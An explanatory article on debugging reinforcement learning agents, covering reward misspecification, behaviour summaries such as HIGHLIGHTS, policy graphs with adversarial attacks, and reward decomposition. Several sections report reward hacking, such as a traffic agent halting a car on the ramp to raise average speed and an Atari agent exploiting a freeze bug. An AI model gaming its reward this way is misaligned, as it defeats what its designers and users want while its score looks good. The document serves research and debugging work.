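# Using explanations to debug reinforcement learning agents

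## What can be wrong with a trained agent, and why does its score not show it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, called a reward, for each one. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and StarCraft, control robots and manage simulated traffic. People write the formula for the reward, and training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. The agent therefore learns to do what the formula scores highly, which may differ from what its designers or users want. Debugging an agent means finding out that it is faulty, what the fault is and how to correct it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning build tools that show people why an agent acts as it does, and one use of these tools is debugging.

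### How an agent learns

At every step the agent is in a state, which is the information that describes its situation. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. For hard tasks the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell why it picks an action by looking at the numbers inside it.

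Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the Q-value, Q(s, a), as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value, so comparing Q-values is one way to see why an agent chose one action over another.

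Now imagine a delivery robot that carries parcels through a busy district. Its designers want it to arrive promptly without crowding pedestrians or draining its battery, and they write:

$$r_t = w_p\,p_t - w_c\,c_t - w_e\,e_t$$

Here p is the progress the robot makes towards the address in one step, c measures how closely it crowds people, and e is the energy it uses. The three weights w on these reward components set how much crowding the designers will tolerate for a metre of progress.

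### What can go wrong

If the designers set the crowding weight too low, the robot pushes through the queue at a bus stop because the time it saves outweighs the penalty. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting. They built nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on them, and measured the results with a "true" reward not used in training. They report that true reward fell with only one of the four misweighted rewards, but with four of the five that had other flaws. The sample is small, but the result fits the simulations of arm movement in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025). With no penalty for effort, changing the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made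 hardly any difference there. Too large a weight on effort, however, made the agent fail the task, as the robot would if it saved energy by never leaving the depot.

If a term is missing from the reward, there is no weight to adjust. The formula above has no term for the parcel's condition, so a robot that takes kerbs at full speed loses no reward when the contents break. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that may learn to accelerate harshly because its reward counts progress and leaves out the passengers. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a reward has a wrong weight or a missing term. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote rewards for a racing game, and researchers could re-weight nearly all of the poor ones until they correlated almost perfectly with a good one. When they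 retrained agents on the re-weighted rewards, performance recovered in one case, but in another the new weights were not enough.

The reward may also be a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. Designers can hardly avoid proxies because, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) points out, nobody can directly measure an aim such as minimising passenger discomfort. A proxy becomes a problem when an agent can raise it without serving the aim. If the robot earns reward for every metre towards the address and loses none for moving away, it can drive in circles and collect reward forever, a loophole that Knox and colleagues describe as common. Behaviour that earns high reward but defeats the reward's purpose is called reward hacking.

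In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the aim was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car never reached its destination.

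Designers often add a reward for an intermediate step so that the agent learns faster. This practice, called reward shaping, can do similar damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for the intermediate goal makes it optimal to stay there. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward once, but a very long spell in an ordinary state follows, so the average reward is lower than it would be from staying at the intermediate goal. Similarly, if our robot got a small bonus for every moment spent in the right lobby, it might stay there.

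The reward formula is at fault in all these cases, but in goal misgeneralisation it can be good. If every address in training had a blue awning over the door, a policy that reads the address would earn the same reward as one that heads for the nearest blue awning, and nothing in the reward favours the first. On a new street, a robot that learned the second policy delivers to a café with a blue awning. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal the problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a different problem that is easy to confuse with this one. Designers check a reward against the situations they have thought of, but the same reward encourages bad behaviour on terrain they did not think of, so the formula does need correcting.

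Finally, the fault may lie outside the reward, such as in the agent's sensors, training data or simulator. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, including sensors that show only part of the situation, delays, and the need to learn from fixed logs of an earlier system. The robot's camera may miss small children, its logs may come from night shifts when the pavements are empty, or the pedestrians in its simulator may always step aside. Agents also exploit software bugs. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents exploited an error that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation ran on.

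### Why the score stays high

The usual measure of a trained agent is its average return, which is calculated from the same reward function that the agent was trained to maximise. If that function is wrong, the score is wrong in the same way, and a high score shows only that the agent learned to do what the function rewards.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward function for a car that totals 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is higher than the score for staying parked. Most people would prefer the parked car, but nothing about the score of 4 shows a problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward by this kind of disagreement, as one that fails to preserve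 the order in which people would rank the outcomes.

Real reward functions fail the same test. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and could work out the relevant totals for nine. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a car that drives halfway and crashes than to one that stays parked. The researchers then asked how often a car may crash before its reward function rates driving below not driving at all. None of the nine set the bar above their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

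A proxy reward can be unsafe even if it broadly tracks the true aim. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, once very early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained agents but usually still high, and true reward fell anyway. Bigger networks tended to get more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the nine cases, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so results from smaller agents gave little warning.

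Measuring the score in new conditions can reveal some of these faults but not others. If the reward is right but the agent has learned the wrong goal, the return will fall when someone measures it on a street without awnings. A flawed simulator also lowers the return once the robot operates in the real world. A misspecified reward causes no such drop in any environment, because the same faulty formula still computes the return. Finding that fault requires a second standard. Pan and colleagues had one because they wrote it themselves, but a designer who had the true reward in usable form would seldom need a proxy. Designers must therefore rely mostly on human judgement of what the agent does and why.

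### How designers set rewards in practice

Reward designers mostly work by trial and error. Knox and colleagues learned how the reward was designed for eight of the driving publications, and in all eight cases the researchers had changed weights or terms until the agent behaved acceptably. The reviewers found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. They suspect that trial and error had already caught them, though it did not catch the preference for crashing over parking.

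In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task, Hungry Thirsty, is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

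In a world of at most 36 squares, 83% of the participants' final reward functions made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water lay in adjacent corners. When food and water lay in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had failed to encode the task.

The transcripts suggest why. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. One reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and gave a reward of 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. Because rewards accumulate, the best policy under that function is to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation.

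Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants "overfit" their reward, meaning they had tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This measure is rather loose. It ignores each participant's own algorithm and settings, so it shows that participants discarded better rewards, but shows less clearly what they had tuned their chosen rewards to. Their computer experiments give stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under different settings and found that the rankings of those functions barely agreed across settings. One reward function did badly at a discount factor of 0.99 and well at 0.8. This makes debugging harder, because bad behaviour after training is not enough to determine whether to change the reward or the learning algorithm.

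Newer studies have found similar results, though they are small. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 example runs, and to 95% when a chart was added. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the result shows how much this feedback helps when the expert makes no mistakes.

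In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One group had the agreement score and the other didn't. Agents trained on the rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other group. The groups had only five and six people, so both figures are very uncertain. Tuning was slow in both groups, at about 44 adjustments per person with the score and 50 without it.

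### Who looks for the fault, and what they can be shown

AI experts, who build such agents, can read a reward function and change it, but the studies above, which are about them, show how little this knowledge protects them. Domain experts know the task. For the robot, one might be a dispatcher who knows which pavements fill up at five o'clock. Muslimani and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which the domain expert states preferences and constraints but cannot write the reward, and the practitioner has to turn them into a formula. Laypeople know neither the task nor the AI, but they include the pedestrians the robot squeezes past, who can say when it comes too close. Knox and colleagues count such bystanders among the people whose interests a driving reward should reflect.

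Domain experts and laypeople hold much of the information that a faulty reward lacks. They may notice that something is wrong without being able to say which weight is responsible, so the explanation has to suit them too. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) mentions an early method that displayed an agent's behaviour as clusters of points on a map, which could mean little to anyone without a background in machine learning.

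Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot left the pavement at a particular point. A global explanation covers the whole policy, such as how the robot generally behaves near people. The choice affects which faults a person can find. A crowding weight that is too low may show in a single decision, if the explanation compares the time saved with the penalty. The robot that drives in circles is harder to detect this way, because each step on the stretch towards the address brings it closer, and the fault is visible only in the whole loop.

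## What can people learn from watching selected behaviour?

People can look for a fault, such as the delivery robot's circling, by watching the agent at work. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, so domain experts and laypeople can do it too. However, a recording shows only what the agent did, and viewers have to work out the reasons themselves. Most of it is also uneventful, and few people will watch hours of a robot travelling along an empty pavement. Researchers have therefore studied what people infer from behaviour and which moments are worth showing them.

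### What observers infer

In *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots in training. One had to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. Each person saw clips from early, middle and late in training. The viewers' estimates of how much the robots had learned rose over time, in line with the robots' rewards.

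People also credited agents with goals the agents did not have. Earlier interviews with nine people about a similar task included the claim that the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. This mistake can hide a missing reward term. If our delivery robot keeps its distance from people only because the street is nearly empty, a viewer may conclude that it is considerate and not check whether its reward includes keeping that distance.

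Viewers can also see a fault where there is none. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, re-examined the 816 written answers from the study with 34 people. Some observers thought the robot had its priorities wrong. One wrote that avoiding furniture was clearly a primary goal, but that the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way. Others took its exploration for random movement or decided it was not learning. In fact, the robot was partway through training, which continued until it had succeeded five times in a row. A designer who trusted these observers might have changed a reward weight when the robot only needed more practice. The paper quotes examples of these mistakes but does not count them, so it is unclear how common they are.

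Hilpert and colleagues propose displaying a signal that rises when the agent is learning a lot. The signal is the average size of the agent's recent prediction errors, which are the gaps between its estimated Q-values and the values its next step suggested. In a simulated cleaning task, the signal peaked before the robot's rewards visibly improved. The researchers have not yet tested whether seeing the signal changes what people think about the agent.

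Under better conditions, people can reason about an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two robots behave on small grids. One robot delivered a package and was penalised for crossing mud, and the other could reduce its penalty for moving by picking up a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that participants could not guess the features' values. Participants watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path on new grids.

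Narayan asked 25 of the participants to explain their answers. Fifteen reasoned mostly about costs, rewards and trade-offs. One, for example, worked out that a detour to a green hexagon, which stood for a recharge station, was not worth taking. These 15 tended to predict the robot's path better than the other ten, but those ten used four different styles of reasoning, so the comparison is weak. Asking people to explain their answers or to correct a wrong path made no significant difference to the results.

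The demonstrations in this study were unusually helpful, since earlier researchers had chosen them to teach one trade-off at a time and the robots always acted optimally for their rewards. But participants did much worse with the skateboard robot at first, because the benefits and drawbacks of its choices were more evenly balanced. This suggests that a slightly wrong reward weight would be hard to spot by watching the robot.

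### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

A behaviour summary is a short selection of clips that shows how an agent acts. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that selects the clips automatically. It looks for states in which the choice of action matters most, and measures the importance of a state s as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

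The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates this gap at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips, five in the experiments. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one in it only if the new state is more important. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states and ends ten steps after the important one, so viewers can see what led to the decision and what followed. After adding a clip, the algorithm waits 50 steps before considering another, to prevent overlaps.

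The most important states may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary if it differs from the rest.

To see how this could fail, suppose we summarise the delivery robot's behaviour in two clips. The table compares a robot that works properly with one whose crowding weight is far too low. The Q-values are invented and, for simplicity, differ only at the bus stop.

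| Situation | Sound robot: best and worst Q-value | Importance | Faulty robot: best and worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pavement | 9.0 and 8.6 | 0.4 | 9.0 and 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Kerb of a busy road | 8 and −12 | 20 | 8 and −12 | 20 |
| Beside a charger with a low battery | 6 and 1 | 5 | 6 and 1 | 5 |
| Queue at a bus stop | 7 (go round) and −8 (push through) | 15 | 7.5 (push through) and 7.0 (go round) | 0.5 |

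The sound robot's summary contains the road and the bus stop. The faulty robot's summary contains the road and the charger, where it behaves well. The faulty robot pushes through the queue, but the formula gives that moment a low importance score because the robot's Q-values for pushing through and going round are almost equal. The low weight that causes the bad behaviour therefore also keeps it out of the summary.

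The diversity variant might include the bus stop in the summary. If the summary already contained a clip of clear pavement and the algorithm judged it the closest match to the bus stop, the bus stop would replace it, because the bus stop's 0.5 is higher than the pavement's 0.4. Whether this happens depends on how the designers measure similarity and which clips are already in the summary.

Amir and Amir warn of a version of this problem, in which a poorly trained agent may not rate the states that people care about as important. They suggest combining the importance values of several agents, but that would help less if all the agents had learned from the same faulty reward. Similarly, if the circling robot can correct a wrong turn with little loss of reward, no state on its loop has a large gap, and the loop may never appear in the summary.

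Other researchers have questioned the formula. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to a small version of Pac-Man and finds that it selects states right next to the food, where a player needs little guidance. The formula also uses the lowest Q-value, which can belong to an action that no sensible agent would consider. *I Don't Think So* (2021) therefore uses a version of HIGHLIGHTS that measures the gap between the best and second-best actions. This version would still miss the bus stop, because it relies on the same faulty Q-values.

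### Do the clips help people judge an agent?

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man after 200, 400 or 2,000 rounds of training. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better player.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game. Those clips were misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early. HIGHLIGHTS raised the odds by a factor of 2.4 compared with random clips, but the difference was clear for only one of the three pairs of agents. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS worked better than random clips for all the pairs. The diversity variant improved on the original only for the two weakest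 agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment they did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. The researchers suggest that viewers of a short summary do not know what it leaves out.

These results show that selected clips can help laypeople rank agents by skill. All three agents had the same reward and differed only in how long they had trained, so participants didn't have to find a faulty reward or say what was wrong. Saulières describes later work that adds saliency maps to the clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds a breakdown of the expected reward, and ASQ-IT, another later tool, lets users choose the clips.

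### Can viewers find a fault that researchers built in?

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to a test of debugging. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across floating logs to reach a lily pad. One agent was well tuned. The second could see cars from too far away, so it crossed the road very cautiously and often ran out of moves. The third had a faulty reward, with a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river instead of 200. Reaching a lily pad earned only 5,000, and this agent never reached one in 2,000 test games. It crossed the road and then stayed out of the river until a car hit it or its moves ran out. (The researchers also gave it lower starting Q-values, which discouraged exploration, so the reward may not explain all of this.)

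Their summaries drew on several kinds of moment, which they call interestingness elements:

- states that the agent visits often or rarely
- states where it nearly always takes the same action, or where its actions vary
- states that it values more or less than all the states it could reach next
- the most likely route from a low-valued state to a high-valued one

The researchers made 11 kinds of summary from these elements and analysed answers from 77 people. Each person saw six kinds, with the three agents side by side, and was led to believe the agents were human players. The questions included where each player spent its time and where it needed more practice.

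No kind of summary worked for every agent. People who saw only the agents' worst moments underrated the well-tuned one. For the overcautious agent, the researchers scored answers about practice from 0 (a perfect match with the truth) to 1 (the largest possible mismatch). The score was 0.75 when people saw only rare situations but 0.04 when they saw a mixture of rare and common ones. More variety did not always help, as a summary with one clip of each of six kinds led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence.

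People misread the agent with the faulty reward whichever summary they saw. They thought it needed practice everywhere, although its difficulty was jumping onto the logs. Its mismatch scores were high, at 0.44 or more for every summary, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers based the correct answer on where each agent lost lives, and this one never died in the river because it never went in, so someone who correctly named the river as the problem would have been marked wrong. The viewers' answers are better evidence, and they show that viewers did not single out the river.

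There may have been little more to learn from the clips. The agent did much the same thing in every game, so each way of choosing moments produced similar scenes. The participants also thought they were watching people play, so they had no reason to suspect that a reward was shaping the behaviour. The study did not test AI experts, who might well check the river penalty after seeing a frog refuse to enter the water.

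### Mapping the policy and attacking it

A summary can also be a diagram. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) build on their earlier method, CAPS, which groups similar states and draws each group as a point on a graph. Arrows between the points show the agent's actions and how likely each one is to lead to another group. CAPS also labels the groups in plain English. As a local explanation, xSRL adds to each group the task reward and safety cost that the agent can expect. Two additional networks learn to estimate these values by observing the agent, so the method does not need access to the agent's own network.

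Developers can then use the graph to attack the agent. They find the states with high expected safety costs, force the agent to take harmful actions there and draw a second graph of what happens. If the agent performs badly, they can add a safety shield, which replaces any action whose expected cost is above a set limit with a safer one. In a navigation task, attacks on half of the selected states made the agent about 72% less safe. The attacks had little effect on an agent with the best of the three safety patches.

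This approach could find faults that HIGHLIGHTS would miss, because its risk estimates come from a separate safety cost rather than the agent's reward. If the delivery robot's designers had listed crowding as a safety cost, the bus stop could show up as dangerous even if crowding had a low weight in the reward. If they had forgotten crowding altogether, it would be missing from both the safety cost and the reward.

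The graphs predicted 63% of the original agent's actions when nobody was attacking it, but only 32% to 34% for the patched agents. In user studies, 270 students and online participants answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last column shows the percentage of people who picked the safer of two agents, averaged over the three patches.

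| Explanation | Agent under attack, no patch | Agent under attack, with patch | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph only (CAPS) | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

Most of the benefit came from the graph, and adding the numbers changed little. Participants had also seen videos of an unpatched agent failing and a patched one succeeding, so they may not have needed an explanation to pick the safer agent. Shefin and colleagues present xSRL as a debugging tool for developers, but they carried out the attacks and repairs themselves, so their study does not show whether other developers could use it to find a weakness in an agent.

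### Can people tell whether a correction helped?

People who have tried to correct an agent need to know whether the new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and an agent that moved around a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and a small amount for each step. Participants knew these values. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected actions they disagreed with, and the system then proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections.

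The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

- The first group only read that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically.
- The second group watched the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections.
- The third group watched both policies on a randomly chosen board.
- The fourth group watched both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

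The last three groups could accept or reject each update. In the first group, 74% of the updates improved the agent's score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards. Some corrections therefore raised the score on one board but lowered it on others.

When an update improved the score on the original board, people who saw that board chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. But when an update lowered the average score over all 18 boards, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 73% of the time, while those who saw the original board did so only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The robot's designers could make the same mistake if they corrected its behaviour at one bus stop and then checked only that stop.

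Participants could not easily tell which kind of demonstration helped them most. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds, and participants who saw the original board gave the highest ratings for understanding how their feedback had changed the agent. But those who saw the largest difference ended up with the best agents on average, significantly better than the agents from the random-board and text-only groups.

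This method would be harder to use on an agent with a misspecified reward. Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to find the board with the largest difference, and designers who have misspecified the reward do not have the true one. *I Don't Think So* offers a possible way round this by selecting clips in which two policies choose different actions in the same situation. Designers could train a second delivery robot with a higher crowding weight and look for places where the two robots act differently. The queue at the bus stop would be one such place, and a dispatcher could say which robot had behaved better there.

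## Which objective is driving the agent's choices, and is it weighted wrongly?

When the reward is a sum of terms, reward decomposition can show designers which term made the delivery robot push through the queue at the bus stop. Clips of the robot can't show this. Reward decomposition gives an action's expected future reward separately for each term, so designers can see what the robot stood to gain by pushing through and what it gave up.

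### Splitting a Q-value into its components

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of components, as in the robot's formula. Putting that sum into the definition of the Q-value gives:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}w_i\,r_{i,t+1}\Big]=\sum_{i}w_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{i,t+1}\Big]=\sum_{i}w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The middle step works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the weights are constants. So the Q-value of a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted sum of the component Q-values. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and point out that the components can be as complicated as the designers like, as long as they are combined linearly.

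The robot at the bus stop can go through the queue or take a longer way round. The numbers below are invented, and each already includes its weight.

| | Progress | Crowding | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, through the queue | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Long route, round the queue | 7 | −0.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Difference | +3 | −3.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The robot takes the short route because its total is 0.5 higher. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls the bottom row a reward difference explanation and draws it as a bar chart. The row shows that the gap is small, and HIGHLIGHTS would therefore skip the bus stop, only because large advantages and a large disadvantage nearly cancel out.

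The row also shows how small a change in the crowding weight would change the robot's choice. If the designers multiply that weight by k, the short route's lead becomes 3 − 3.5k + 1, which reaches zero at k = 4 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.14. Raising the weight by a little over 14% would change the decision. The designers can't tell from this calculation whether the robot should go round. But if a dispatcher says it should, they know roughly how much too low the crowding weight is, provided that crowding is the weight at fault.

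Three bars are easy to read, but some rewards have many more components. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had over ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts:

- The first part is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages of the chosen action.
- The second part is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. Its total must exceed what the advantages would add up to without the smallest of them.

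The short route's only disadvantage for the robot is 3.5 points of crowding. Its 3-point advantage on progress doesn't outweigh that, so the first part of the explanation needs both progress and energy. Without energy, the advantages total 3 points, less than the crowding disadvantage, so crowding goes into the second part. The shortened explanation therefore keeps all three components and is no shorter than the full one. If the short route's lead on progress were 4 points, progress alone would be enough and energy would be left out.

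Shortening the explanation could also hide a fault. Suppose the crowding weight were a tenth of its present size, so that the disadvantage shrank to 0.35, and the reward also had a term for wheel wear, with a disadvantage of 0.6. Progress alone would outweigh both. The second part of the explanation would then need only one disadvantage, and the definition prefers the larger, so it would mention wear and omit crowding. Someone looking for a weight that is too low should check all the bars.

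A missing term has no bar, so decomposition cannot show that the robot's reward leaves out the parcel's condition, although a dispatcher reading the labels might notice. Decomposition may be better at revealing problems with proxies. Suppose the address is 50 metres away but the bar for progress is worth several hundred metres. The robot can only collect that much by covering the same ground repeatedly, so a designer might detect the circling from one decision, even though each step looks harmless.

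Many reward functions already consist of separate terms in the code. When a function returns only one number, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite it so that it returns each component separately.

### Do the bars describe the agent's real behaviour?

A component value is useful only if it estimates the reward the agent will actually collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA, an existing method designed to speed up learning, doesn't estimate this. It learns each component's Q-value as if the agent would pursue that component alone from the next step on. For our robot, the progress bar would show the value of charging ahead regardless of pedestrians and the crowding bar the value of avoiding people regardless of progress, although no robot could do both.

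In a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, the researchers saw an HRA agent stand directly below the treasure and walk into a wall until the game ended. Its bars showed that, for every move that kept the game going, it expected to collect some gold later as well as the treasure. Each estimate was reasonable on its own, but the agent could not achieve them together.

Another method, decomposed SARSA, learns from an agent that still takes random actions to explore, so its values include accidents that the finished agent would not have. Juozapaitis and colleagues fix both problems by changing the update. At each step, their algorithm finds the action with the highest total value, then updates every component as if the agent will take that action. They prove that this converges to the correct component values when the agent stores them in a table. Neural networks have no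 such guarantee, but in the grid world the network's errors fell almost to zero.

They then applied the method to Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the reward-tuning study described earlier. Its reward combines rewards for landing safely, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and shaping rewards for behavior such as slowing down and approaching the pad. The agent learned to land safely and consistently, so its score gave no reason for concern. But its bars showed that the shaping rewards governed almost every decision. Even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the minimal explanation consisted of speed and distance to the pad. The researchers had not expected this. An agent that relies on shaping rewards may perform well as long as they favor the same actions as the real goal, but designers would want to know about this reliance before changing the shaping rewards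 or the goal.

The bars also revealed a mistake in training. An HRA agent expected large positive rewards from components that can only be penalties, such as the one for high speed, an error that is hard to see in the total. The researchers traced it to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting neural networks, which had produced small positive errors early on that later updates amplified. However, the people who built the tool did these case studies themselves and did not test whether anyone else could use it to find the same faults.

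### Why a large component can have no influence

Comparing bars works well when an agent has a few actions to choose from, but it is awkward when the agent can choose any steering angle. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI adapted decomposition to these agents. Their algorithm, SAC-D, is based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others estimate Q-values. SAC-D gives the estimating networks a separate output for each reward component.

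Their first attempt performed worse than SAC. SAC trains two estimates of each Q-value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating it. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component made the total too low, so SAC-D takes all the components from whichever network has the lower total. The researchers also added a method that balances the components' training when their updates to the network conflict. With both changes, the agents did slightly better than SAC on average across eight simulated tasks, so getting the explanation did not reduce average performance in these tests.

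The more important addition is a measure of influence. Ideally, it would compare the best policy with the one that would be best if a component did not exist. Finding that second policy would take a new round of training for each component, so MacGlashan and colleagues approximate it by comparing one small improvement to the action with and without the component:

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\rVert=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert\nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\rVert$$

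Here Q¬i is the total without component i, λ is the size of the step, and ∇ₐ measures how steeply a value changes as the action changes. The expression on the right follows because the other components cancel. A component's influence therefore depends on its slope, not its height. Suppose our robot also earned 50 points for delivering the parcel, and both routes led to the door. Delivery would have by far the tallest bar, but its value would be the same for both routes. A designer who halved the delivery weight because of its tall bar would not change this decision.

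Weights can mislead in the same way. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a Pac-Man agent trained with equal weights on all its reward components. The agent earned 1 point for an ordinary pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze is full of them.

MacGlashan and colleagues tracked how much each reward component influenced agents' decisions as they learned Lunar Lander. Over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence to the end, which agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues saw with a different algorithm. The reward for landing had almost no influence early in training, and some components never had much influence.

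They also describe three faults that they found and corrected. The first was in what the Lunar Lander agent could observe. They compared each component's predicted value with the reward the agent went on to receive, and the predictions for landing went flat near the end of the game when they should have kept changing. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and nothing the agent observes changes during that time, so the agent could not tell how long it had been waiting. The researchers added an input that counts the time since the craft stopped moving, and the predictions improved markedly. Changing a reward weight would not have given the agent this information.

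The second fault was in the predictions for crashing. A crash can only lower the score, but once the agent had learned to land, the predicted value was close to zero and sometimes positive. The researchers forced it to stay negative, which made the bars easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's landings.

The third case did involve a weight. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot crosses ground with pits and other obstacles, earning reward for moving forward and losing some for falling. Early in training, some agents simply stood still. They predicted almost no reward from moving forward, and the penalty for falling had much more influence on their choices. Untrained agents fall far more often than they walk, and the penalty was discouraging them from trying. The researchers set the weight on falling to 0.01 at first and raised it to 1 during training. Agents then made significantly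 more forward progress in the early stages and learned faster.

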